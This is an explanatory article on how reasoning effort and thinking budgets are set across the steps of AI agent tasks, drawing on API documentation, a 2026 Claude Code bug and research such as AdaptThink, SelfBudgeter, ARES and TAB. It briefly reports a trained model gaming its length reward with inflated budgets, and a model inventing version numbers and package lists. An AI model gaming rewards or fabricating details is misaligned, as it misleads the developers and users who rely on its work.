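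More reasoning beyond that point had the opposite effect. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from low to extra high effort on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 among tasks it solved at every effort level. Calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, partly because the model checked its work more. Input charges rose 3.5-fold, close to the 3.7-fold increase expected if they grow with the square of the number of calls. Each task ran only once per level, and the comparison excludes tasks that only high effort solved, but it still shows that extra reasoning doesn't reliably shorten a trajectory.

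Other evidence suggests that agents waste enough steps for some reasoning to save at least as much time or money as it takes. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each of 500 bugs. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Accuracy did not rise steadily with cost. But an agent may repeat itself because the bug is hard, so these runs don't show that a little more reasoning early on would have prevented the repetition. Kim and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, which made every call longer but reduced average latency because the agents needed fewer steps.

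The saving fits into the earlier rule for when to keep reasoning. At a step the agent can undo, the loss L is mostly the cost of repair. At $0.11 a step, a ten-step repair costs $1.10. Halfway through the 100-step task, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost about 4 cents to generate and re-read, so they pay for themselves if they cut the risk of needing that repair by more than 3.6 percentage points. On a difficult bug, where reasoning might cut the risk by 20 points, those 4 cents would save 22 cents on average, not counting the time spent waiting.

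Reasoning before the production delete costs 28 cents and reduces the risk of error by only 0.6 percentage points. If the damage could be undone in ten steps, the expected saving would be less than a cent, and an agent that reasoned only to keep its own bill down would skip the reasoning. Spending the 28 cents is justified by the potential $10,000 loss, which doesn't appear on the provider's bill.

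## Thinking between tool calls

Reasoning before the production delete can prevent an error only if the serving system lets the agent reason at that step. The serving system is the provider's software that runs the model and answers the agent program's requests. It must let the model reason after a tool result as well as at the start of a task, and carry earlier reasoning forward so the model can build on it. It must also let the program request more reasoning at some steps than at others without losing the prompt cache. Anthropic's recent models can do all of this, with restrictions that vary by model.

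### A turn with two tool calls

Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, groups steps into turns. A turn starts when the user sends a message and ends when the model finishes its reply, including any tool calls. Each step is a separate request, but the whole billing-bug task, with its 100 calls, could be a single turn.

In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks for the total revenue from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and access to a database.

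| What the model receives | Reasoning only at the start | Interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Plans both calls, then calls the calculator | Plans the multiplication, then calls the calculator |
| 7,500 from the calculator | Queries the database at once | Decides to look up the average, then queries the database |
| 5,200 from the database | Answers at once | Works out that the difference is 44%, then answers |

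Both versions make the same calls and give the same answer, so the extra reasoning doesn't help here. It would matter more if a result were surprising. Suppose the database returned 5.2 because it stores revenue in thousands. With interleaved thinking, the model could catch the mismatch before it starts its reply, instead of having to catch it while writing the answer.

The difference is larger for the production delete. If the agent reasons only at the start of the turn, it finishes reasoning about the delete before it sees the list of duplicates. It could plan to watch for shared email addresses, but it couldn't think about the particular records that share one.

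Claude models automatically interleave thinking with tool calls in adaptive thinking, the mode in which the model decides on each request whether to reason. Support varies by model in the older mode, where the developer sets a token budget. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 interleave only if the request includes a special header, and Opus 4.6 doesn't interleave in this mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 never does. The API accepts the header for Haiku but ignores it, so a developer could easily believe the agent is reasoning between calls when it isn't.

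With interleaving, the token budget also covers the whole turn. An agent could spend most of it on a difficult bug on the scratch branch and have little left for the delete.

### Why the program must return the reasoning

When the model calls a tool, it stops partway through its reply. To let it continue, the program has to send the earlier reasoning back with the tool result. Otherwise the model would have a record of its calls but not of the reasoning behind them.

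The program can't read the full reasoning it sends back. Anthropic gives it either a summary or an empty field, plus a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The program sends this block back unchanged, and the server decrypts the signature and restores the original reasoning to the prompt.

The program must return these blocks while the model is using tools, and may not edit or reorder them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a stricter rule that arrived with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The server now checks that nothing before a reasoning block has changed, and may reject the request if the program has altered the instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message. A program that shortens old tool results to save tokens could fail this check.

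How long the reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. Recent Claude models keep it from all earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models keep only the current turn's reasoning, and the server removes it when the user sends a new message. (A switch to another model can also discard it.)

This could cause trouble at a consequential step. Suppose an agent running on Sonnet 4.5 works out which duplicates are safe to delete and then asks the user to confirm. The user's "yes" starts a new turn, so the server removes the reasoning and the agent writes the delete command without it. The agent can guard against this by stating its conclusions in the message to the user, since visible text stays in the record.

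### The Claude Code bug of March 2026

In spring 2026, some Claude Code users worked for days with an agent that kept losing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to a change on 26 March in how the program handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the cached text had expired, so the server would have to process the whole record again. Removing old reasoning first would shorten the record and make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Anthropic meant the program to do this once and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

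Because of a bug, once a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request told the server to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using tools, the server dropped the reasoning from the current work as well. The agent kept calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

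Users also complained they were reaching their usage limits faster than expected, and Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible. The prompt cache works only for text that matches an earlier request exactly, starting from the beginning. When a block of reasoning disappears, the match ends there, and the server must reprocess everything after it. If 60,000 tokens follow the missing block, reprocessing them costs $0.30 at the illustrative prices used earlier, while reading them from the cache costs $0.024. A change intended to save tokens could therefore make a request more expensive.

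The complaints came from real work, but they don't show how much the missing reasoning mattered. Anthropic published no before-and-after score for the bug. Claude Code also defaulted to medium effort instead of high from 4 March to 7 April, and for 12 days of that period some users had both problems.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product, and the company needed over a week to identify the cause. It was hard to find partly because it appeared only in stale sessions, and probably also because an agent without its earlier reasoning still makes valid tool calls, so nothing visibly breaks.

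In the billing task, the agent might work out at step 40 that two people in a household can share an email address. If the program then drops that reasoning, the agent at step 90 still has the query and the rows it returned, but not the conclusion it drew from them. It could work this out again before the delete, but only if it reconsiders the data.

### Asking for more reasoning at one step

An agent program can easily have the model reason throughout a task, but it is harder to keep the reasoning short for 89 steps and then ask for more at the deletion step.

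Anthropic allows only one thinking mode per turn, so a developer can't leave thinking off and switch it on partway through a turn for a high-stakes step. If the program tries to change modes between a tool call and its result, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. A developer who switched thinking on just before the production delete would therefore get a delete with no reasoning behind it. This can't happen on several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, because developers can't turn thinking off.

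The program can instead raise the effort level for one request. But the server writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level can break the match with the cached text. In a short demonstration script from Anthropic, the second request reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third lowers the effort from high to medium, reads nothing from the cache and stores all 3,546 again.

At the illustrative prices, each such miss adds about $0.55 with a 120,000-token context. Raising the effort for the delete and lowering it afterwards could cause two misses, adding about $1.10 when the reasoning tokens themselves cost only $0.04. That is still worthwhile when the reasoning is worth $60, but it would cancel the benefit at most smaller steps. The penalty is larger on Claude Fable 5.1, because Anthropic cut the price of cached reads to $0.25 per million tokens but left the price of cache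 writes unchanged. Reading 120,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.03, while storing them again costs $1.50 if writes are priced at the usual 1.25 times the input price of $10 per million.

Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends changing the effort level when something else will break the cache anyway, such as compaction, which rewrites much of the stored conversation. Another good time might be when the program pauses for the user to confirm the delete. The cache may expire while the user decides, and the user's reply starts a new turn, so the program can also change the thinking mode.

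Since September 2026, newer Claude models have also let developers change effort without losing the cache. The program ends the record with a new system message, which carries the developer's authority rather than the user's. In an example from AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, this message contains only a new effort level and no text. Everything before it stays the same, so the cached text still matches. Anthropic released the feature in beta for Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it now also works on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

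Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* allows a message that only changes the effort level to follow any turn. That appears to include a tool result, so a program could set the effort separately for each step.

The program still has to set the effort before the model chooses its next call, so it has to predict that a delete is coming. Alternatively, it could wait until the model requests the delete, hold the command, and return a result saying that the command has not run. It could then raise the effort for the model to reconsider. This would add one step, and a step cost about $0.11 on average in the coding sessions described earlier.

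The program could also withhold the delete tool until late in the task. An Anthropic beta feature lets programs add a tool partway through a conversation without losing the cache. The program could raise the effort at the same point, since the model can delete things from then on.

A plain-language instruction can also change how much the model reasons at a step, and it keeps the cache intact. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message that deserves more thought and "Answer directly without deliberating." to one that doesn't. The effect can depend on the exact phrasing, so developers need to test it on their own tasks. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore an instruction in a system message placed right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to resist malicious instructions hidden in such results.

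### Settings that remove reasoning

Developers can also remove reasoning from a step by accident. Some models let the program force a call to a particular tool. A developer might do this at the production step to ensure that the delete goes through an approved function and not a hand-written command. On models that accept forced calls in adaptive mode, such as Claude Opus 5, the response then starts with the tool call, with no reasoning before the delete.

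Forcing a read-only check is less risky, because the model can reason about the result on the next request. The newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls. For these, Anthropic recommends letting the model choose the tool and using a separate feature to ensure the arguments have the right format. To get reasoning before a call, the developer should explain in the prompt when to use the tool.

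The "between_tools" setting, which exists only for Claude Sonnet 5.5, is the model's lowest thinking setting, although its name suggests that it saves reasoning for the steps between calls. It turns off reasoning at the start of a response but keeps progress updates, which are short notes to the person watching about what the agent has found and what it will do next. The model writes at most one note before each call and may write none. Anthropic distinguishes these notes from interleaved thinking. The setting also prevents the program from changing the effort level partway through a conversation, so it is a poor choice for an agent that has to reason more carefully before deleting something.

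### No guarantee of reasoning before the delete

Raising the effort to its maximum doesn't guarantee that the model will reason at a given step. According to an older Anthropic guide, Claude always thinks at the "max" level, but according to *Effort*, which covers newer models, a request that only processes tool results can skip thinking at any level. The request that leads to the production delete may well be such a request, because it adds only a list of duplicates from the database to the record.

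A program that requires reasoning at this step should therefore check the response for reasoning and hold the delete if there is none. This check is harder on models that write progress updates, because the updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning and both are empty by default. With a beta display option, progress updates normally include text while reasoning blocks stay empty, so the program can usually tell them apart.

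Other providers offer similar effort settings. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a PHP library, lists equivalents for OpenAI, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the library translates a single scale from "none" to "max" into each provider's terms. Such a scale sets how much the model thinks but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

Anthropic advises developers to adjust effort to the complexity of the task, which would mean lowering it for the one-line delete. With per-message effort, the program could raise it instead, but it would first need a way to detect that the delete is the step with $10,000 at stake.

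## Models that choose how much to think

If the agent program can't tell which step deletes production data, it can let the model decide how much to reason. In adaptive thinking, the model decides using habits from its training, so how much it thinks depends on what that training rewarded. Published methods mostly train on math problems, where every wrong answer counts the same.

### Skipping the reasoning

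A reasoning model usually writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and then answers. It can skip the reasoning by writing the closing marker first. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models to choose whether to reason on each problem. Before this training, the larger model did about as well without reasoning as with it on the easier problems in MATH500, and slightly better without it on the very easiest.

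The training data consisted of 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.05 for skipping the reasoning. From this score, the training algorithm subtracted the original model's average on the same problem. The model therefore learned to skip if

accuracy without reasoning + 0.05 > accuracy with reasoning

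provided that the left-hand side also beat the original model's accuracy. In other words, it learned to give up reasoning that added less than 5 percentage points of accuracy.

The original model reasoned about every problem, so without intervention it would never have skipped reasoning and received the bonus. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the first token of each training attempt. Half the attempts began with the closing marker and half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright".

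After training, the choice needs no separate controller, because the model makes it with its first token. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Test set | Answered without reasoning | Accuracy, before and after training | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 99.6% | 87.9%, 91.0% | 682, 309 |
| MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 76.6% | 90.2%, 92.0% | 3,674, 1,875 |
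| AIME 2024 (olympiad level) | 6.3% | 53.5%, 55.6% | 10,306, 8,599 |

The model had learned to tell hard problems from easy ones. This behavior carried over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where responses were about a third shorter and no less accurate.

The size of the bonus matters a lot on hard problems. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of AIME attempts on which the smaller model skipped reasoning from 0.2% to 83.5%, and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 26.7%.

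A decision that rests on one token may also be somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was substantially longer. The difference persisted when the researchers forced each opening on every question, so the length didn't depend only on the question's difficulty.

### Predicting a budget

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write down a token budget before starting a problem and then keep to it. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,630 correctly solved problems, using the length of each solution as its budget. This taught the model the format and roughly how solution length varies with the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 30,000 more mathematics problems, scoring its attempts and adjusting the model according to the scores.

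| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Response in the wrong format | −1 |
| Correct answer | 0.5 to 1, depending on how well its length fits the budget |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 to 0, depending on how well its length fits the budget |
| Budget larger than the original model needed for a correct answer | −0.4 in addition |

Correct answers score at least 0.1 and wrong answers score at most 0, so a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one. If the original model failed a problem, any budget is acceptable, so the model can learn to allow more tokens for harder problems.

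The model also learned to exploit the score. When Li and colleagues allowed a wide fixed margin between the declared budget and the response length, the model began to declare inflated budgets and write responses near the bottom of the permitted range. They fixed this by narrowing the margin during training.

The final 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote responses 61% shorter on average across three test sets. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1% on GSM8K but fell from 22.2% to 21.1% on AIME 2025. A version rewarded only for format and correctness scored 84.6% on GSM8K with responses almost as short, so the budget was not responsible for all of these changes. The budget terms had the most effect on AIME, where they cut the average length from 11,095 tokens to 4,288.

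The model writes its budget before the solution, so a user can see roughly how long the answer will take and stop it. The user can also set the budget instead. An agent program could likewise set a larger budget before the production delete, although Li and colleagues did not test the method on tool calls.

### Budgets within a solution

A single budget applies equally to the whole solution, even if only one line is hard. *Thinking Economically* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Hierarchical Adaptive Budgeter, a method that works at two levels.

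At the upper level, a router predicts whether each problem needs a short, medium or long solution. To create its training labels, Gao and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen-Max, write several solutions of different lengths to each problem, and kept the shortest correct one. At inference, the router's choice becomes an instruction in the prompt, such as one to solve the problem in three or four lines of working.

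At the lower level, the model learns which lines need more tokens. Gao and colleagues estimate a line's difficulty from its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. They also reduce the token budget slightly and measure how much worse the model predicts the solution. If its predictions get much worse, training puts more weight on quality and less on brevity. These steps happen only during training, and at inference the model allocates tokens as it has learned to.

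With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 79.5% to 82.1% and cut the average response from 482 tokens to 327. The test had only 78 problems, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. On GSM8K, the method solved 440 of 462 problems with 211 tokens on average. When Gao and colleagues used the same length category for every problem, one category solved 439 with an average of 173 tokens, so choosing a length for each problem gained very little on GSM8K.

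### What the reward can teach

All three methods train on whether an answer is correct. AdaptThink compares success rates with and without reasoning, SelfBudgeter uses the length of an earlier correct answer, and the Hierarchical Adaptive Budgeter uses the shortest correct solution along with perplexity. These signals all indicate how difficult a problem is. None of the methods penalizes failure more on one problem than on another, so the model can't learn from this training which problems have higher stakes.

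AdaptThink's rule is the earlier inequality, (p₀ − p₁) × L > c, with the loss L fixed at 1 and the cost c at 0.05. Reasoning before the production delete lowers the risk of error by 0.6 percentage points, but the rule requires more than 5, so the trained model would skip the reasoning. For the model to reason there, a wrong delete would need more than eight times the weight of an ordinary error in training. In dollars, a wrong delete costs as much as 20,000 wrong edits on the scratch branch.

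Perplexity would probably point the same way, because a one-line delete is standard text that a model predicts easily.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a newer method, has the same gap. It estimates whether longer or shorter reasoning currently helps on each question and rewards the model accordingly. Its experiments indicate that length mainly affects accuracy on questions the model gets right only some of the time. The method would therefore treat a deletion that goes right 99% of the time as almost solved, and give the model little reason to think longer about it.

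Mathematics is popular for this kind of training because a program can check the answers, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for using it. They expect that training on other subjects with checkable answers would improve their results. But adding subjects would not be enough to teach a model to account for stakes if every wrong answer still carried the same 1-point penalty. Rewards that shorten reasoning have the same limitation unless they weight errors by consequence.

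A model may still have learned something about stakes from its original training text, which includes plenty about production databases, or from the many kinds of task that companies train deployed models on, mostly with unpublished rewards. The argument shows only that these methods don't train a model to reason more when more is at stake.

### Effort levels in deployed models

According to Anthropic, Claude adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request. It may answer a simple factual question directly, but it reasons more about a multistep mathematics problem or a tricky bug. Developers influence this mainly by setting the effort level to low, medium, high, extra high or max. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning for simple tasks, and at high effort it almost always reasons.

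Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. If a developer moves an agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level, the agent therefore runs at a lower effort level at every step, including the high-stakes ones.

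At lower effort levels, Claude reasons less, makes fewer tool calls and writes them more tersely. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts. In the billing task, a low-effort agent might neither consider shared email addresses nor run the query that would have revealed them.

Some of Anthropic's suggested prompts could make this worse. One, meant to reduce reasoning across a whole conversation, ends, "When in doubt, respond directly." Anthropic also suggests that an agent program encourage reasoning at planning steps and suppress it at routine confirmations. That suits most tasks, but a confirmation may be the last step before the deletion.

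OpenAI's GPT models have a similar setting, called reasoning effort. Higher effort doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, and one score fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort to 0.693 at the highest.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) examines the effort setting in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, by comparing the length of their reasoning with human reaction times on six kinds of reasoning task, at three effort levels. The two matched almost equally well at every level. Effort seemed to set an upper limit on length, while training had already fixed how the models divided their reasoning among problems. If other models work this way, raising the effort allows a model to reason longer about the delete but doesn't specifically encourage it to.

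Google's hosted Gemini models also take an effort setting, according to the Nette documentation. Google's open Gemma 4 models have a flag that switches reasoning on. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tests models on mechanical simulations, reasoning raised the scores of two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B by 5% to 9%, but it could lower the scores of Qwen models. With reasoning, responses grew from dozens of tokens to a few thousand.

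### The Claude Code complaints of early 2026

Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort when the model launched in February 2026, and some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. The company made medium the default for everyone on 4 March.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting high effort on a single turn, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the high default, and it later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". Most people evidently leave the effort level alone, so few would raise it before a risky step. The average loss in internal tests could also be small even if the loss at a rare step like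 the delete were serious.

The most detailed complaint came from a systems programmer, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. He had Claude analyse 6,852 of his session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
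| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reading a file before changing it is an easy check, so the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 is worrying. The analysis attributes it to less reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text in March, so the analysis estimated its length from the encrypted signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks with both, text length and signature length had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median reasoning block had shrunk by 67% by late February.

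The data come from one user, who also changed how he worked. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more in March, across ten projects. Claude had deleted his January logs, which held much of his work. Judging by the percentages, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, so the measure varied a lot even before the decline. Claude also wrote the analysis, which is not neutral and ends with a plea to "give me back my ability to think".

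Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) disputed the link the analysis had drawn between the decline and the hiding of the reasoning text. He replied that hiding the text changed only what users saw and had no effect on the reasoning or its budget. He added that Claude may have wrongly concluded that there had been no reasoning because it found none in the stored transcripts. He pointed to two other changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning: the lower effort default and adaptive thinking, which became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February.

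His reply is convincing about the hidden text, but it doesn't explain the drop in file reads, which the analysis counted directly from tool calls. The timing suggests the effort change was not the main cause either. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The switch to adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but it coincided with a new model, and the user's projects may have changed too. The bug that removed earlier reasoning began on 26 March, after the last period in the table.

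### Turns with no reasoning at all

In a separate comment, Cherny reported on five transcripts that a user had submitted. In some turns, the model had made up details, including a version number for Stripe's payment API, part of a commit identifier and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning in those turns, whereas the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default did not cause the errors. Cherny thought adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to certain turns, and he said Anthropic was investigating.

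One might expect this from a model that allocates reasoning by difficulty. A version number is easy to write, and nothing in the text shows that the number is a guess. A little reasoning might have led the model to look it up. A made-up package list does little harm in a draft, but it could do a lot in a script that runs on a production server.

Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how often this happens. Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning were correct, and there may have been many. He suggested that users temporarily replace adaptive thinking with a fixed budget. One user found that this made a huge difference, while another kept getting similar errors. Anthropic later attributed the quality problems to three other changes and didn't mention adaptive thinking.

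### Telling the model what is at stake

A developer might try to fix this by telling the model that a mistake would cost $10,000. No published experiment seems to have varied the stated stakes of the same step and measured how long a model reasons. The closest is the exam study by Fan and colleagues, in which point values had little effect on how the models divided their tokens.

Other experiments have varied the stakes, but they measured models' choices, not their reasoning. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the stakes in decision problems by 10, 100 and 1,000. Qwen's choices became less consistent with economic rationality as the stakes rose, which is the opposite of what one would want before a high-stakes action. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) sets out a test of whether the stakes change a model's willingness to take risks. Its gambles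 offer tokens that stand for extra computing hardware, more helpful behaviour or money at $10 a token.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about any such test. Rescaling the payoffs in cooperation games changed the cooperation rates of five models, by up to 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Grok. Cooperation often rose in some models while it fell in others, and much of the change occurred with payoffs too small to matter to a person. A model might therefore reason longer about "$10,000" because of the number itself, without connecting it to the damage.

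Higher effort also has mixed effects on how models weigh consequences. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical results of two actions. Several models did this less at higher effort, but OpenAI's Sol did it more at extra high effort than at high effort, and Anthropic's Sonnet barely changed between the two settings tested.

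Developers can check whether their own agents think longer when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's API now reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. A developer could give the agent the same delete task over repeated runs, describing the target as a test copy in some and as production in others, and compare the token counts. If the counts are about the same, describing the stakes in the prompt isn't enough to make the model think longer.

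## Allocating reasoning across the steps of a task

A developer who doesn't trust the agent to decide how much to reason can use an allocator, a separate small model or controller that sets the reasoning budget for each step. Three allocators from 2026, ARES, TAB and PORA, learn from different evidence. ARES learns which effort level reproduces a known correct action. TAB learns from whether the whole task came out right within a token limit. PORA learns from running the same task to its end twice from the same point, once with short reasoning and once with long. The information in each allocator's training labels determines what it could learn about the production delete.

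### ARES: the lowest effort that repeats a known action

*ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts a small 1.7-billion-parameter router model in front of the agent. Before each step, the router reads the task, the history and the latest result, writes a few sentences about the situation, and picks low, medium or high effort. In most of the tests, the agent is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Because the router changes only the effort, not the model, the researchers expect the agent to reuse its stored computation from earlier steps. On Claude models, this reuse works only with the newer per-message effort setting.

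The training labels come from trajectories that ended in success. When the researchers collect these themselves, they run the agent at high effort and keep its shortest successful run. They then take the steps one at a time. With the history up to that step in the prompt, the agent chooses its next action three times at each effort level. A tool call counts as correct if it names the same tool as the original and has the same key parameters, and a judge model compares search queries and messages. An effort level is sufficient if

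correct actions in K attempts ≥ M

with K = 3, and the label is the lowest sufficient level. The description of the method asks for a majority (M = 2), while the description of the experiments asks for all three. Labelling step by step keeps the work manageable. A 100-step task has 3¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of effort levels, but this procedure needs only 900 attempts.

The researchers labelled 43,358 steps from customer-service tasks, and 57% needed only low effort. They first trained the router to imitate the labels, then trained it further on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The reward for a successful task was 5 points minus the average penalty per step, which was 0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The reward for a failed task was zero.

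| Success rate | Always low | Always medium | Always high | ARES | Reasoning tokens saved, compared with always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 35.2% |
| τ-bench retail, after reinforcement learning | | | | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| τ-bench airline | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 22.3% |
| τ-bench airline, after reinforcement learning | | | | 42.0% | 84.8% |
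| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 8.0% | 34.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 37.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45.3% |

The headline saving of 52.7% comes from the retail tasks. The airline saving is larger but less impressive, because an agent fixed at medium effort matched the router's success rate using 98,000 reasoning tokens, compared with the router's 133,000. The retail router also worked fairly well with a larger agent, gpt-oss-120b. The routed agent had a success rate of 65.2%, compared with 67.8% at constant high effort, and used 23% fewer tokens. Constant medium effort had a success rate of 62.0% and used 80% fewer tokens than constant high effort.

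On WebArena, the router mostly chose low effort for the opening steps. It chose high effort most often when the agent went back to an earlier page or revised its plan, and Yang and colleagues describe these steps as high-stakes. They matter for finishing the task, but going back a page is among the safest actions an agent can take on a website. The router's prompt reserves low effort for steps where "the risk is low", but the labels don't record risk, so training gives the router no examples of what low risk means.

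### What three attempts can detect

Suppose that at low effort the agent gets a step wrong one time in five. The chance that it gets at least two of three attempts right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.896

so the majority rule labels the step "low" about 90% of the time. Under the stricter rule it still does so 51% of the time. These figures are the same whether the error misfiles a note or empties a customer table. The production delete, with an error rate of 1% without long reasoning, would pass the majority rule 99.97% of the time and the strict one 97% of the time.

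Fixing this with extra attempts would take a lot of compute. To reject a 1% error rate 95% of the time, the strict rule would have to require 298 correct attempts in a row, and high effort, with an error rate of 0.4%, would then also fail the test 70% of the time. A better label would be the effort level that minimizes error rate × loss + cost. For the delete, that sum is $100 without the long reasoning and $40.04 with it. For the edit on the scratch branch, it is $0.02 without the long reasoning and $0.05 with it. The label would be high for the delete and low for the edit, but someone would have to supply the loss for each step and run enough attempts to estimate the error rates.

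Matching against a known action can also penalise checking. If high effort leads the agent to query names and dates of birth before deleting anything, its next action differs from the reference, and the procedure counts this as an error. Keeping the shortest successful run makes this worse, because it favours runs that skipped a check and happened to be right.

The reinforcement learning could correct some of this, since it scores whole tasks. In a 100-step task, raising one step from low to high effort lowers the score by 0.008 points, so the success rate must rise by about 0.17 percentage points to make up for it. High effort on the delete raises the success rate by 0.6 percentage points, which is enough, provided that the success check detects missing customers. But the router trains on only 16 attempts per task. If errors occur in 1% of attempts, there is an 85% chance that none of the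 16 contains one, and then the attempts with less reasoning score higher.

### TAB: one token limit for the whole task

ARES labels each step without accounting for the tokens other steps will need. If the whole task has a token limit, tokens used early aren't available later. TAB (Turn-Adaptive Budgets), developed by Jali and colleagues, therefore treats setting the budgets as a sequence of decisions.

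In their experiments, one model splits a mathematics problem into two to five sub-questions. For each, a small budgeting model reads the conversation so far, rates the sub-question's difficulty from 0 to 4, and so sets a budget of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. A third model, trained to write to a requested length, answers within roughly that budget. When it has given the final answer, the budgeting model receives the reward

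r = accuracy − 0.001 × max(0, tokens used − B)

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and B is the limit for the problem. Tokens cost nothing up to the limit, but exceeding it by 1,000 cancels the value of a correct answer.

The training algorithm samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every budget decision within an attempt then gets the same credit or blame, even if only one affected the answer. That may be tolerable with five sub-questions, but in the billing task, the decision before the delete would get the same credit as 99 others.

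Jali and colleagues trained versions of TAB with different limits and compared them with fixed budgets on five mathematics test sets. The averages over the five sets are:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens per sub-question | 54.6% | 4,095 |
| TAB, limit of 5,000 | 58.5% | 3,556 |
| 2,048 tokens per sub-question | 59.4% | 6,087 |
| TAB, limit of 8,000 | 62.7% | 5,606 |
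| 4,096 tokens per sub-question | 65.3% | 11,317 |
| TAB, limit of 10,000 | 65.8% | 7,798 |

According to the paper's summary, TAB saves up to 35% of tokens at equal accuracy, and a variant that sees all the sub-questions in advance saves up to 40%. With the 10,000-token limit, TAB used 31% fewer tokens than the largest fixed budget and was slightly more accurate. The training problems and main tests are all mathematical. Gains were smaller on three further tests, which cover theorems, algorithmic puzzles and graduate-level science. None of the experiments involves tools or actions that could do damage.

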